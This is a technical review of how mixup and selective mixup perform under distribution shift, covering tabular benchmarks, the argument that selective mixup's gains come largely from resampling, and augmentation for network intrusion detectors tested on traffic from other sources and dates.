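| Low college completion | other types of college | 68.9 | 84.5 | 74.6 |
| Hospital readmission | other admission source | 50.6 | 61.2 | 56.7 |
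| Food stamps | other US region | 78.0 | 81.5 | 78.5 |
| Income | other US region | 60.2 | 81.3 | 79.4 |
| Voting | southern states | 75.4 | 86.0 | 85.1 |
| Diabetes | other ethnic groups | 82.6 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| Death in hospital | other insurance | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.6 |
| Length of intensive care | other insurance | 54.4 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| Unemployment | no high-school diploma | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.6 |

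Mixup was no more accurate than the ordinary network on any of the nine tasks. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±2.4 points for college completion, ±1.4 for voting and less than ±1 for the rest, but they account only for the random sampling of test rows. When Gardner and colleagues retuned the ordinary network on three tasks, its accuracy on new domains varied by up to 1.5 points. Mixup's losses on college completion, readmission and food stamps are larger than 1.5 points, but its losses on voting and diabetes are not.

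Mixup lowered average accuracy on new domains from 79.5% to 75.2% across the nine tasks. Much of this loss came from the unemployment task, and without it the loss is 2.6 points. On that task mixup did far worse than always answering "no", which suggests that training failed. Very little can be learned about mixup from the two intensive-care tasks, because the ordinary network barely learned anything on them either. CatBoost, a program that builds boosted trees, reached 67.4% on one of them, predicting length of stay.

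Other methods had these problems too. On the diabetes task, four other methods designed for new domains also scored 82.6%, no better than always predicting the most common answer. One of them scored only 80.0% on the unemployment task. These results may be partly due to how the benchmark trained this family of methods.

The range of α is another possible cause. The search drew α evenly between 0.1 and 10, so about 91% of random draws would mix more strongly than α = 1. In Kadra and colleagues' study, ordinary mixup with tuned strength usually improved networks slightly on tabular data. TableShift is therefore good evidence against this implementation of inter-domain mixup, but it is less informative about weak mixing of random rows.

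### Accuracy at home and accuracy elsewhere

Gardner and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on the training domains tended to have higher accuracy on new ones, with a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods. Accuracy on the training domains and the change in how often the answer was "yes" together accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy on new domains.

Part of this correlation arises because some tasks are easier than others on both the training domains and the new domain. It therefore doesn't prove that the better of two methods on the training domains will also be better on the new one. Mixup's results do fit that pattern, however. On the six tasks where mixup lowered accuracy on the training domains, it also lowered accuracy on the new domain. The losses averaged 4.3 points on the training domains and 6.4 on the new domain, so mixup didn't trade accuracy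 on the training domains for robustness.

Label shift, a change in label frequencies between training and test data, matters for mixup in particular. In the TableShift task on public health insurance, 22% of the training population has coverage, compared with 64% of the test population. Mixup preserves the class frequencies of the training data on average, so it can't prepare a model for such a change. The methods in TableShift that target label shift didn't remove the performance gap either.

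### Tabular models pretrained for drift

A different approach is to pretrain a model on data that drifts. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) modifies the artificial tables used to pretrain the TabPFN transformer, using a second causal model to vary the strength of the relations between columns over time. The user then supplies dates along with the labelled rows and the new ones.

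Drift-Resilient TabPFN can continue a trend beyond the last training period, which blending examples can't do. Helli and colleagues report that it reached 74.4% accuracy on 18 datasets, eight of them artificial, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternatives. The alternatives included the original TabPFN, boosted trees and the applicable methods from Wild-Time. Pretraining for drift can therefore help on small tables with dates, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out mixup.

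Helli and colleagues summarise two further tabular benchmarks, WhyShift and Wild-Tab. In both, methods designed for robustness did not consistently beat standard approaches. Wild-Tab covers regression, so the pattern isn't limited to yes-or-no tasks.

### Confidence under shift

If a model makes more mistakes in a new domain, its confidence should at least fall too. The mixup results from DomainBed, WILDS, Wild-Time and TableShift don't show whether this happens, because they measure accuracy or ranking but not how well confidence matches accuracy.

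Soft labels make a network less confident, which improves calibration if the network is overconfident and worsens it if the network is already underconfident. This may explain some of the disagreement over whether mixup improves calibration. On ImageNet, Bassam and colleagues found that mixup widened the gap between confidence and accuracy, while Carratino and colleagues removed much of that gap at α = 0.5 by rescaling inputs and outputs.

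A network can look better calibrated on a new domain even if its confidence doesn't respond to the change in data. Suppose its accuracy on familiar data is 90% and its average confidence is 80%. If its accuracy falls to 78% in the new domain and its confidence stays the same, the gap between the two shrinks from ten points to two. A useful test therefore has to report confidence and accuracy on both familiar and new data.

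RegMixup adds the mixup loss to the ordinary loss, so the network also trains on unmixed examples with hard labels. This should reduce the underconfidence, by an amount that depends on the weight of the mixup loss.

### Which shifts show gains

Choosing which pairs to mix helps most clearly when a known feature, such as a background or a colour, is spuriously linked to the label and some training examples break the link. It then greatly improves performance on the worst-performing group, but upweighting rare groups is simpler and worth trying first. Plain mixup is unreliable for this purpose.

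Mixup's effect on performance with new image styles, places and hospitals depends on the dataset and is usually within two points either way. Wild-Time shows no gain distinguishable from noise on data from later years. TableShift shows no gain on tables from a new region or population, and mixup does not help when the main change is in how common each class is.

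## Ablations that separate mixing from resampling

LISA's two pairing rules (same class from different domains, and different classes from the same domain) are opposites, yet both seemed to help, and upweighting without any mixing achieved most of the same gains. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad, 2023, revised 2024) examines where such gains come from. They could come from averaging examples, or from the pairing rule changing how often the model trains on each kind of example, which is a form of resampling.

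### How a pairing rule resamples the data

Suppose 77% of the training examples belong to class A and 23% to class B, and every example gets a partner from the other class. In 100 pairs, the first members are 77 As and 23 Bs, and their partners are 77 Bs and 23 As. That makes 100 of each, so the model trains on balanced classes even without averaging the pairs.

The general theorem says that pairing across classes never makes the class frequencies less even. Let p_i be the share of class i among C classes, and q_i its share among the partners. The proof assumes that a partner is equally likely to come from any of the other classes, which gives

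q_i = (1 − p_i)/(C − 1)

The share of class i among all drawn examples is r_i = (p_i + q_i)/2, and the theorem states that

H(r) ≥ H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i

H is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally common. The two sides are equal only if the classes were balanced to begin with. Substituting q_i into r_i shows the size of the effect:

r_i − 1/C = (C − 2)/(2(C − 1)) · (p_i − 1/C)

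With two classes the imbalance disappears, with three it shrinks to a quarter of its original size, and with very many it shrinks to about half. For example, three classes with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% end up with 45%, 27.5% and 27.5%. If the partner is instead a random example from outside the class, more of the partners come from common classes, and the largest share falls only to 49%. The theorem's conclusion still holds then.

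Pairing across domains evens out the domains in the same way. A rule that requires only the same class, or only the same domain, doesn't change any frequencies, but combining conditions can change them a lot. The table shows this for Waterbirds, the set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. It gives each group's expected share in percent, calculated from the group sizes. The shares that Teney and colleagues report for these rules are within two percentage points of the calculated ones.

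| Pairing rule | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 73 | 4 | 1 | 22 |
| Different class | 47 | 3 | 2 | 48 |
| Same class, different background | 38.5 | 38.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Same background, different class | 37 | 13 | 37 | 13 |

Pairing examples across classes balances the classes, but the background still predicts the type of bird almost perfectly. Both of LISA's rules remove that correlation, and the second also balances the classes.

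### The unmixed-pairs control

To separate the effects of mixing and resampling, Teney and colleagues select pairs exactly as selective mixup does but put both members into the batch unmixed. They then drop half of the examples at random to keep the usual batch size. Any difference from standard training must come from resampling. Earlier studies of selective mixup omitted this control.

The experiments covered every pairing rule based on class and domain, with and without mixing, on five datasets. They also included plain mixup and ordinary resampling, which draws classes, domains or their combinations equally often. Each result is averaged over nine runs with different random seeds. The results appear as bar charts, so the comparisons below mostly rank the methods rather than give exact differences.

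The control isn't perfectly matched. A batch of 32 blends contains material from 64 examples, while an unmixed batch contains 32. The researchers also tuned the general training settings for standard training and used them for every method. This may put mixup at a disadvantage, since it often needs longer training and less weight decay.

### Two datasets where resampling was enough

On Waterbirds, plain mixup had lower worst-group accuracy than standard training. The best selective rule, "same background, different class", did no better than drawing all four combinations of bird and background equally often. The rules also ranked similarly with and without mixing. Resampling therefore seems to account for the whole gain from selective mixup.

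In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the domains are the groups that the comments mention. "Same domain, different class" was again clearly the best rule for selective mixup, but it worked even better without the mixing. None of the combinations beat sampling every class-domain pair equally often. The 2024 version nevertheless lists CivilComments among the datasets where mixing helps, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

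Yao and colleagues had found that LISA outperformed upweighting on this dataset, but they used a larger language model and a different pairing rule (same class, different domain), so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

In the main experiments on both datasets, Teney and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network, so mixing could not improve the network's internal features. These experiments therefore could not test the claim in the thesis *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) that mixup improves the feature extractor, although the thesis accepts that resampling often comes close to mixup-based methods. Teney and colleagues repeated part of the work with the whole network trainable and got similar results, but they used only one seed on CivilComments.

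### Two datasets where mixing added something

The yearbook task is to tell men from women in school portraits. Models train on photographs from 1930 to 1970, are tested on later ones, and are scored by their accuracy in the worst test period. Plain mixup did slightly worse than standard training, while sampling both classes at equal rates clearly helped. Among the rules applied without mixing, only those that paired different classes improved on standard training, as the resampling explanation predicts.

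With mixing, pairing different classes no longer helped, but pairing within a class clearly did. Since same-class pairing doesn't change any frequencies, this gain must come from the mixing. Combining balanced classes with same-class mixing gave the best result.

Teney and colleagues describe the effects of mixing and resampling as additive and largely independent. In the yearbook results, however, mixing helped when pairs came from the same class but cancelled the benefit of pairing different classes, which suggests that the two effects interact.

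They also measured how far each rule's training data were from each test period, in both class frequencies and images. Rules that brought the training data closer to the test data generally had higher accuracy, but this relation reversed in the first two test periods. The classes in those periods were less balanced than in the training data, so training on more balanced data moved the model away from the class frequencies in those periods.

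The arXiv task is to assign a paper to one of 172 research fields from its title. Plain mixup clearly beat standard training on this task. The selective rules beat standard training even without mixing, and adding mixing raised their scores by a roughly constant amount. Wild-Time had found plain mixup slightly worse than standard training on the same task, but it used the full dataset and reported average accuracy, whereas Teney and colleagues used a tenth of the data and reported accuracy on the worst time period.

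Resampling can also overcorrect. Drawing all 172 fields equally often did very badly, because the test frequencies are closer to the training frequencies than to a uniform distribution. A diagnostic run resampled the training data to match the fields' actual test frequencies, which would be impossible in practice. The result fitted the trend of the other unmixed rules, whose accuracy rose as their class frequencies approached those of the test data. This supports the view that the pairing rules mostly correct for label shift on this task.

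The unmixed rules were much more accurate than the mixed ones on the training years but less accurate on later years, so validation data from the training years would have wrongly favoured the unmixed rules.

### Hospital records

In the readmission task, the closest of the five to tabular data, the model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 15 days.

Teney and colleagues first had to fix the benchmark, because they found that the transformer used in Wild-Time did worse than always predicting the more common outcome. That constant prediction would be right for about 66.5% of the later patients, while Wild-Time's models scored between 56.9% and 61.3%. The Wild-Time results for this task therefore provide little evidence about mixup.

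They replaced the transformer with a simple model that learns a vector for each diagnosis or treatment code, sums these vectors and applies a linear classifier. Instead of accuracy, they measured the probability that the model ranks a random readmitted patient above a random one who was not readmitted, where 50% is chance.

Plain mixup and balanced sampling, which draws both outcomes equally often, each did slightly better than standard training. Pairing patients across classes without mixing them matched balanced sampling, as it should with two classes, and mixing those pairs added a little more. When the researchers combined balanced sampling with random partners, mixing the pairs made almost no difference. All these gains are small in absolute terms. The chart for the worst test period spans only 52% to 57%, so even the best model could barely rank the patients.

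The paper attributes the gains to class frequencies. The more common outcome makes up 78.2% of the training data and 66.5% of the test data. Balanced sampling with random partners brings its training share to 64.3%, close to the test share. But pairing across classes also helped, even though it brings the training share to 50%, which is further from 66.5% than the original 78.2%.

The ranking score also doesn't depend on how common each outcome is in the test data, so matching the test frequencies probably doesn't explain the gain. Resampling is still a plausible cause, more likely because balanced batches give the model more training on the rare outcome.

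### When balancing the classes backfires

In all five datasets, the test is more balanced than the training data. In the three Wild-Time datasets, the classes become more even in later years. In Waterbirds and CivilComments, the balance comes from the score, since worst-group accuracy treats rare and common groups as equally important. Teney and colleagues call this pattern a regression toward the mean and warn that it is an accident of the benchmarks. They chose these datasets because selective mixup was already known to help on them, so we can't tell from them how common the pattern is elsewhere.

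If the test data are less balanced than the training data, pairing across classes should do harm. Take the classes at 77% and 23% again, and an input pattern that is three times as common in class B as in class A. These are the probabilities of class B for such an input:

| Class frequencies | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% B (pairs across classes) | 75% |
| 77% A, 23% B (original training data) | 47% |
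| 95% A, 5% B (test data) | 14% |

On these inputs, a model trained on the balanced pairs predicts B and is wrong 86% of the time, while one trained the standard way predicts A and is usually right.

Teney and colleagues tested this by reversing the yearbook task. They trained on the portraits from 1970 to 2010 and tested on the older ones, so the classes were less balanced in the test data than in the training data, the opposite of the original task. The methods that had improved accuracy in the original direction now reduced it, as predicted.

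The finding comes from a single dataset, and reversing it changes more than the class frequencies, because hairstyles, clothes and photographic quality also change in the opposite order. Taken literally, the finding also covers same-class mixing, which had helped in the original direction. Same-class mixing doesn't change the class frequencies, so their imbalance can't explain why it would fail in reverse.

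### Gains that resampling can't explain

The 2023 version attributes much of selective mixup's improvement to resampling, while the abstract of the 2024 version has "some" instead of "much". The weaker claim fits the evidence better because some of LISA's reported gains involve no resampling.

On three of the WILDS datasets, LISA paired examples by class alone. Choosing a random partner from the same class leaves the frequency of every class, domain and combination unchanged, so LISA's lead over standard training on the cell images must come from something else, such as the mixing itself. The same reasoning applies to its gains on yearbook photos and paper titles in Wild-Time, although the yearbook gain was within the noise. Teney and colleagues also found that same-class mixing helps on yearbook photos, which suggests that the benefit there doesn't come from resampling.

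Several papers use the name LISA for different pairing rules, so readers have to check which rule a result refers to. Teney and colleagues studied only the basic form of selective mixup. Other versions add terms to the loss, and it is unknown how these terms interact with resampling.

### Later comparisons

*Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (2023) combines mixup with extra weight for underrepresented examples. Without using group labels, it beat plain mixup in the worst group by 33.8 points on Waterbirds, 38.9 on CelebA and 2.9 on CivilComments. The weighting evidently matters a lot on the first two datasets, but this comparison can't show whether mixing helps, because both methods use it.

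Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on six text datasets, each with two classes and two sources or groups. In the training set, about 80% of the examples from one source were positive, compared with 20% of those from the other. These proportions were reversed in the test set. The two classes were equally common in both sets, as were the two sources, so a gain can't come from balancing the classes alone, only from breaking the link between class and source.

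The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. Upsampling draws rare combinations of class and source more often, and downsampling discards examples of common ones.

| Task (source or group) | Standard training | Mixup | LISA | Upsampling | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes (institution) | 83 | 84 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Death in hospital (admission route) | 37 | 37 | 42 | 47 | 47 |
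| Hate speech (data source) | 51 | 52 | 56 | 58 | 61 |
| Death in hospital (sex) | 28 | 29 | 47 | 46 | 51 |
| Logical relation of two sentences (genre) | 36 | 36 | 64 | 56 | 63 |
| Toxic comments (group mentioned) | 51 | 53 | 67 | 67 | 72 |
| Average | 47.7 | 48.5 | 60.5 | 60.2 | 63.5 |

Plain mixup was never more than two points better than standard training. LISA helped much more, but its average was almost the same as upsampling's, as the resampling explanation predicts. The four combinations of class and source make up 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of these data, and both of LISA's rules pair a common combination with a rare one. Each combination therefore makes up 25% of the drawn examples, as it does under upsampling.

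LISA beat upsampling by eight points on the sentence task, where the spread between runs was at most two points. But downsampling came within a point of LISA on that task, so mixing may not explain the gain. On most of the other tasks, the spread between runs was large enough to hide differences of a few points.

Tan and colleagues didn't test unmixed pairs, and no replication of that control on further datasets seems to have appeared by late 2026. Papers on new methods still tend to compare one way of mixing with another. For example, *Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2025) compares three pairing rules, all of which use mixing. The rule designed to contradict the bias in the data gave the most stable improvement, but such a rule also changes which examples the model trains on.

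Anyone who tries selective mixup can easily run the missing control by keeping the pair-selection code, skipping the averaging and dropping half of the examples at random. If the score on the target domain stays the same, ordinary resampling is the simpler choice. It is also worth estimating how common each class will be in deployment before using any rule that pairs different classes.

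## Network traffic: tests on other networks and dates

Intrusion detectors are rarely used on traffic from the same source as their training data, but researchers often test them on held-out traffic from the same capture, where most do well.

These tests mostly use four scores. Recall is the share of malicious flows that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged flows that are malicious. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. The false positive rate is the share of harmless flows that the detector flags.

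### How much detectors lose on other data

Verkerken and colleagues tested detectors that learn without labelled attacks. The detectors' accuracy was on average 25.63% lower on a second, related dataset than in the usual test on a single dataset.

In *One Task to Rule Them All*, Akbari, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied the related task of recognising the online service behind an encrypted connection. They trained up to 19 classifiers on labelled traffic from one large network and tested them on traffic from another. They designed the test to exclude concept drift, meaning changes in a service's traffic over time, but the best classifiers still scored only between 30% and 40%. A method that copies the label of the most similar training example scored close to that.

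*Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (Yan, Lang and Li), presented at the security conference CCS in November 2026, provides the most direct evidence on mixup. It also reports results without any augmentation. The table gives the F1 scores of three of the paper's ten models, first on held-out traffic from the training source and then on traffic from a different source.

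| What changes | LSTM | TMWF | MATEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server and attack tool | 0.999 → 0.387 | 0.998 → 0.762 | 0.995 → 0.147 |
| Whole network | 0.838 → 0 | 0.805 → 0 | 0.769 → 0.340 |
| Date, one week later | 0.921 → 0.766 | 0.893 → 0.729 | 0.886 → 0.702 |
| Date, eleven weeks later | 0.901 → 0.750 | 0.886 → 0.728 | 0.857 → 0.685 |

An almost perfect score on familiar traffic is evidently a poor guide to performance elsewhere. LSTM and MATEC scored nearly the same on familiar traffic in the first row but very differently on the new server.

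Detectors that use flow records have the same problem. *A transfer-aware, deployment-oriented evaluation framework for NetFlow-based intrusion detection systems (TAN-IDS)* examined the flows that detectors misclassified on a second dataset. Many were short or small attacks whose totals looked like harmless traffic from the training network.

*Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?* (Corsini and Yang, 2023) argues that changes in traffic affect the features more than the labels, since a disguised attack is still an attack. That would make covariate shift the main problem. But if the same totals usually come from harmless traffic on one network and from attacks on another, the relation between input and label has changed too. No method that only spreads out the training inputs can fully correct for that.

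### Shortcuts in the public datasets

Some of the high scores on familiar traffic come from spurious correlations. In CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset of staged attacks, Yan and colleagues found that many botnet flows contain three consecutive packets of 60, 182 and 60 bytes. Searching for this pattern without machine learning finds the botnet traffic with 88.57% recall and 93.34% precision, but losing one of the packets would break the pattern.

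They found more shortcuts in CIRA-CIC-DoHBrw2020. This dataset covers DNS over HTTPS, which encrypts a computer's requests for the addresses of websites. Its malicious traffic comes from tools that smuggle other data through such requests. Three features separate the classes for the wrong reasons:

- Malicious flows often last over 500 seconds, while most harmless ones are far shorter.
- One attack tool always uses a TCP window size of 501, a value that most harmless flows never have.
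- The capture software recorded the link layer as "sll" for malicious traffic and "eth" for harmless traffic. This reflects how someone recorded the packets and has nothing to do with the attack.

LUCID, a detector that uses all three features, reached an F1 score of 94.89% on new browsers and attack tools. When Yan and colleagues altered or removed those features, its score fell below 50%. A cross-source test can therefore also be misleading if both sources share the same recording fault.

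The traffic in this dataset is also very repetitive. An LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step, reached an F1 score of about 93% after training on only 1% of the data.

Mixup does little to remove such shortcuts, as with the source address in a flow table. Blending two botnet flows that both start with 60, 182 and 60 bytes gives a flow that starts the same way. Blending one of them with a harmless flow that starts with 60, 60 and 1,460 bytes, using λ = 0.7, gives a flow that starts with 60, 145.4 and 480 bytes and has a label of 70% "botnet", so the pattern weakens in proportion to the label.

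Collecting cleaner data is difficult. Akbari and colleagues describe a group that set out to build a malware dataset without shortcuts. The group had to go through three rounds of training a model, inspecting what the model had learned and collecting the data again.

*The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) recommends using traffic from several networks. An organisation can usually record its own harmless traffic but may have no attack traffic. It can use malicious traffic from other networks, first to test its detector and then, if the detector fails, to extend the training set. The paper calls this "mixing" network data, by which it means pooling whole examples, not averaging them.

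If pooled data takes all its harmless flows from one network and all its attacks from another, any feature that identifies the network also predicts the label, as "sll" did. Including both classes from each network is safer. TAN-IDS found that training on pooled datasets consistently improved F1 and recall compared with training on one dataset and testing on the other. But pooling makes the second network part of the training data, so a fair test on an unseen network requires a third.

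### Six splits, ten models and seven augmentations

Yan and colleagues tested mixup on packet sequences. They divided existing data into six pairs of training and test sets.

| Split | Harmless traffic, training → test | Malicious traffic, training → test |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Firefox → Chrome | Iodine → dns2tcp, dnscat2 |
| Server | AdGuard, Cloudflare → Google, Quad9 | Iodine, dnscat2 → dns2tcp |
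| Combination | four browser–server pairs → the other four | dns2tcp → Iodine, dnscat2 |
| Network | CIC-IDS2017 → CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | web attacks, infiltration → web attacks |
| MAWILab | 12 May 2024 → 19 May 2024 | same two days |
| Private data | 2 June 2024 → 19 August 2024 | same two days |

The first three splits divide the DNS dataset. In the test data, the harmless traffic comes from a new browser, new servers or new pairings of familiar browsers and servers, and the attacks come from at least one tool that is absent from the training data. Because both the harmless traffic and the attacks change, a low score could be due to either.

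Only the network split tests a detector in an entirely different environment. It's also the smallest, with 81 malicious flows in the held-out part of the training source.

The last two splits use traffic from real networks, recorded at the same monitoring points on both dates. Their labels are less reliable, because automated anomaly detectors labelled MAWILab, and traffic in the private dataset was labelled malicious if it came from certain suspicious addresses.

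The ten models are an LSTM, a simple convolutional network, a transformer and seven designs made for traffic. Most take packet lengths as input, and some also take packet directions or the gaps between packets. Yan and colleagues cut sequences longer than 100 packets to that length and filled shorter ones with zeros.

When mixup blends a 20-packet flow weighted 70% with a 100-packet flow weighted 30%, the shorter flow has only padding in the last 80 positions, so the blend holds 30% of the longer flow's values there. A full packet of 1,460 bytes in those positions becomes one of 438 bytes.

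Besides mixup, Yan and colleagues compared their own method with added noise, shuffling, blanking random values, an earlier form of frequency-domain mixing and a method called Rosetta. Rosetta, which Xie and colleagues published in 2023, imitates what the internet's transport protocol does to packets. For example, it repeats a value later in the sequence, as if the sender had retransmitted a packet. It then trains a network to represent the original and altered sequences similarly. Rosetta works only with packet lengths, so they couldn't apply it to every model.

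They used α = 1 for mixup throughout and didn't tune it for each model. They report one figure per result, with no spread over repeated runs. The missing spread is a weakness because Akbari and colleagues found that retraining the same traffic model by a different process could change its score more than switching to another model.

### Mixing frequencies instead of packets

A Fourier transform rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves. The low frequencies describe its level and slow trends, and the high frequencies describe rapid changes from packet to packet. Frequency-domain mixing takes the low frequencies from one sequence and the high frequencies from another:

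1. Transform the sequences x₁ and x₂ into their frequencies X₁ and X₂.
2. Draw λ between 0 and 1 and place a cutoff at that share of the frequency range.
3. Keep X₁ below the cutoff and X₂ above it.
4. Transform the result back into a sequence.
5. In the original form of the method, mix the labels with weights λ and 1−λ.

Yan and colleagues show how this relates to mixup. Let H be a mask that is 1 for the frequencies taken from x₁ and 0 for the others. The combined frequencies are

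X = H·X₁ + (1−H)·X₂

where the products are taken frequency by frequency. Multiplying frequencies by a mask is the same as a cyclic convolution of the original sequence. This replaces each value by a fixed weighted sum of all the values, with the sequence treated as a loop. Such an operation can be written as a matrix A, so transforming back gives

x = A·x₁ + (I−A)·x₂

where I is the identity matrix. If A = λI, this becomes λ·x₁ + (1−λ)·x₂, which is mixup.

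Mixup takes a share λ of every frequency from x₁, while frequency-domain mixing takes each frequency whole from one sequence or the other. Frequency-domain mixing is therefore closer to CutMix, with frequencies in place of image regions. Its formula would reduce to mixup if every mask entry equaled a constant λ between 0 and 1, but the procedure uses only masks of zeros and ones.

Take the sequences (400, 600, 400, 600) and (100, 200, 300, 600), with averages of 500 and 300. At λ = 0.5, a sequence this short keeps only its lowest frequency, the average. The new sequence combines the average of the first with the variations of the second:

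(300, 400, 500, 800)

Mixup at the same λ gives (250, 400, 350, 600).

If the two flows belong to different classes, the frequency-mixed sequence is labelled as half of each, even though it has the exact shape of the second flow and only the average level of the first. A detector that recognises attacks by their shape could reasonably assign it to the second class. Yan and colleagues make the same objection more generally, arguing that mixup's label weight matches each parent's share of every packet, but that the right weight for frequency-domain mixing is unclear.

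They also point out that neither method creates much variety from repetitive data. Blending near-copies gives another near-copy, and the average of the blends equals the average of the originals. If x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from the same source, mixup multiplies the variance by λ² + (1−λ)², which is one half at λ = 0.5, but frequency-domain mixing leaves the total variance across all positions unchanged.

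### Why low frequencies might carry over

The method assumes that a flow's overall trend carries over to other networks better than its details do. To test this, Yan and colleagues trained convolutional neural networks on sequences that contained only the lower or only the upper half of their frequencies. On their five splits, the models trained on low frequencies did about as well as those trained on all frequencies, and always better than those trained on high frequencies.

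This supports the idea for these data, but local changes affect low frequencies as well as high ones. Changing the length of one packet adds the same amount to every frequency. The low frequencies may still change little in relative terms because they are often large. Yan and colleagues accept that the method may fail when traffic changes so much that its trend also changes.

### The final method keeps plain mixup between classes

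The improved method has two stages. It first imitates small disturbances on a network. It picks 20% of the positions in each sequence, moves some packets by up to two places and adds slight noise to some values. Then it treats each pair according to its labels:

- **Different classes:** ordinary mixup of the sequences and labels.
- **Same class:** frequency-domain mixing within windows of ten packets, keeping the shared label.

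The transform is applied to windows of each flow because traffic changes during a connection. A flow may start with a short key exchange and continue with a long download, and a single transform over the whole flow would combine the two.

The method contains plain mixup, so comparing the two shows the combined effect of adding disturbances and changing how same-class pairs are mixed.

### Where plain mixup helped and where it did harm

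The next table shows ten of the 40 model-split pairs from the first four splits. Each cell gives the F1 score on the new traffic, followed by the false positive rate. These ten are a selection, so their mix of gains and losses doesn't represent the overall results.

| Model and split | No augmentation | Mixup | Original frequency mixing | Final method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, server | 0.569 (0.39%) | 0.756 (0.47%) | 0.801 (0.74%) | 0.914 (1.11%) |
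| Transformer, browser | 0.741 (0.60%) | 0.803 (0.50%) | 0.858 (1.65%) | 0.901 (2.01%) |
| BAPM, combination | 0.676 (0.08%) | 0.704 (0.09%) | 0.644 (0.34%) | 0.812 (2.38%) |
| MATEC, browser | 0.297 (11.08%) | 0.315 (16.24%) | 0.416 (8.87%) | 0.831 (16.35%) |
| Convolutional, network | 0.011 (0.13%) | 0.011 (0.09%) | 0.011 (0.08%) | 0.571 (0.11%) |
| TMWF, server | 0.762 (0.18%) | 0.731 (0.09%) | 0.782 (0.32%) | 0.837 (0.36%) |
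| SmartDetector, browser | 0.994 (0.17%) | 0.956 (0.24%) | 0.968 (0.74%) | 0.999 (0.06%) |
| MATEC, network | 0.340 (0.08%) | 0.294 (0.33%) | 0.332 (0.11%) | 0.520 (0.30%) |
| TMWF, browser | 0.832 (1.62%) | 0.774 (0.15%) | 0.800 (0.71%) | 0.906 (1.66%) |
| BAPM, network | 0.139 (4.98%) | 0.005 (1.67%) | 0 | 0.383 (3.02%) |

Mixup clearly helped the transformer. It helped the LSTM even more on the server split, raising its F1 score from 0.387 to above 0.85. Yan and colleagues describe mixup as relatively strong among existing methods when judged on both F1 and false positives.

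Mixup was unreliable, and in the table it never improved results on the network split. The SmartDetector result differs from the others because Yan and colleagues used augmentation only in pretraining and trained the final classifier on unmixed data.

Mixup worsened TMWF's result on the browser split, but it also made the detector flag fewer harmless flows as malicious. The published precision and F1 scores imply that this test set has about 3.7 harmless flows for each malicious one. We can calculate from these figures that mixup reduced recall from about 76% to 63% and cut the false positive rate by a factor of ten.

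The lost recall may be partly due to mixup smoothing labels towards the class frequencies. If harmless flows are more common in training, this smoothing makes borderline attacks more likely to fall below the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold might then recover some of the recall. Smoothing doesn't explain every result, since MATEC raised more false alarms with mixup.

Rosetta was also inconsistent. On the network split, it raised the convolutional network's F1 score from 0.011 to 0.513, while mixup made no difference. But Rosetta lowered TMWF's score from 0.832 to 0.608 on the browser split and the transformer's from 0.741 to 0.629.

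### Traffic from real networks

On the two datasets from real networks, mixup made much less difference. The table gives F1 scores for four of the models.

| Model | MAWILab: none | MAWILab: mixup | MAWILab: final method | Private: none | Private: mixup | Private: final method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 0.432 | 0.464 | 0.485 | 0.255 | 0.258 | 0.634 |
| MATEC | 0.702 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.685 | 0.694 | 0.686 |
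| SmartDetector | 0.387 | 0.376 | 0.477 | 0.774 | 0.799 | 0.816 |
| LUCID | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.359 | 0.278 | 0.338 |

Most of the changes from mixup are small enough to be due to chance. On the private data, MATEC did slightly better with mixup than with the final method.

The final method's largest gain is on the private data, for Whisper, a detector that already works with frequencies. Mixup left Whisper's F1 score practically unchanged and raised its false positive rate, while the final method raised the score to 0.634 and halved the rate. The gain probably comes mainly from better learning of a task that Whisper had barely learned without augmentation, rather than from robustness to a later date. Without augmentation, Whisper scored only 0.152 even on held-out traffic from the training day, and the final method raised that to 0.737.

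None of these detectors is close to practical use on such traffic. Without augmentation, the four models flagged between 5% and 27% of the harmless flows in the tests where they detected any attacks. At a rate of 20%, a network with a million harmless flows a day would produce 200,000 false alarms a day.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

The final method usually improves F1 by finding more attacks, but it also raises more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are, and they are much more common in most of these test sets than on an ordinary network.

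Take the transformer on the browser split and suppose that one flow in about 1,000 is malicious. If recall and the false positive rate stay as they were in the test, 1,000 attacks among a million harmless flows give these results:

| Training | Attacks found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | about 600 | 6,000 | 9% |
| Mixup | about 680 | 5,000 | 12% |
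| Final method | about 880 | 20,100 | 4% |

Mixup now has the highest F1 score and the final method the lowest, whereas the final method scored higher than mixup in the published results. This is a form of label shift, and it can change which augmentation looks best even if the detectors don't change.

The comparison uses each detector's standard threshold. Yan and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold on validation data, and plot recall against the false positive rate for four models. On the browser split, mixup finds more attacks than the final method for the transformer at false positive rates below about 1%. For the LSTM, it does so only below about 0.1%. At higher rates, the final method finds more attacks. On the private data, the curves for all the methods lie close together.

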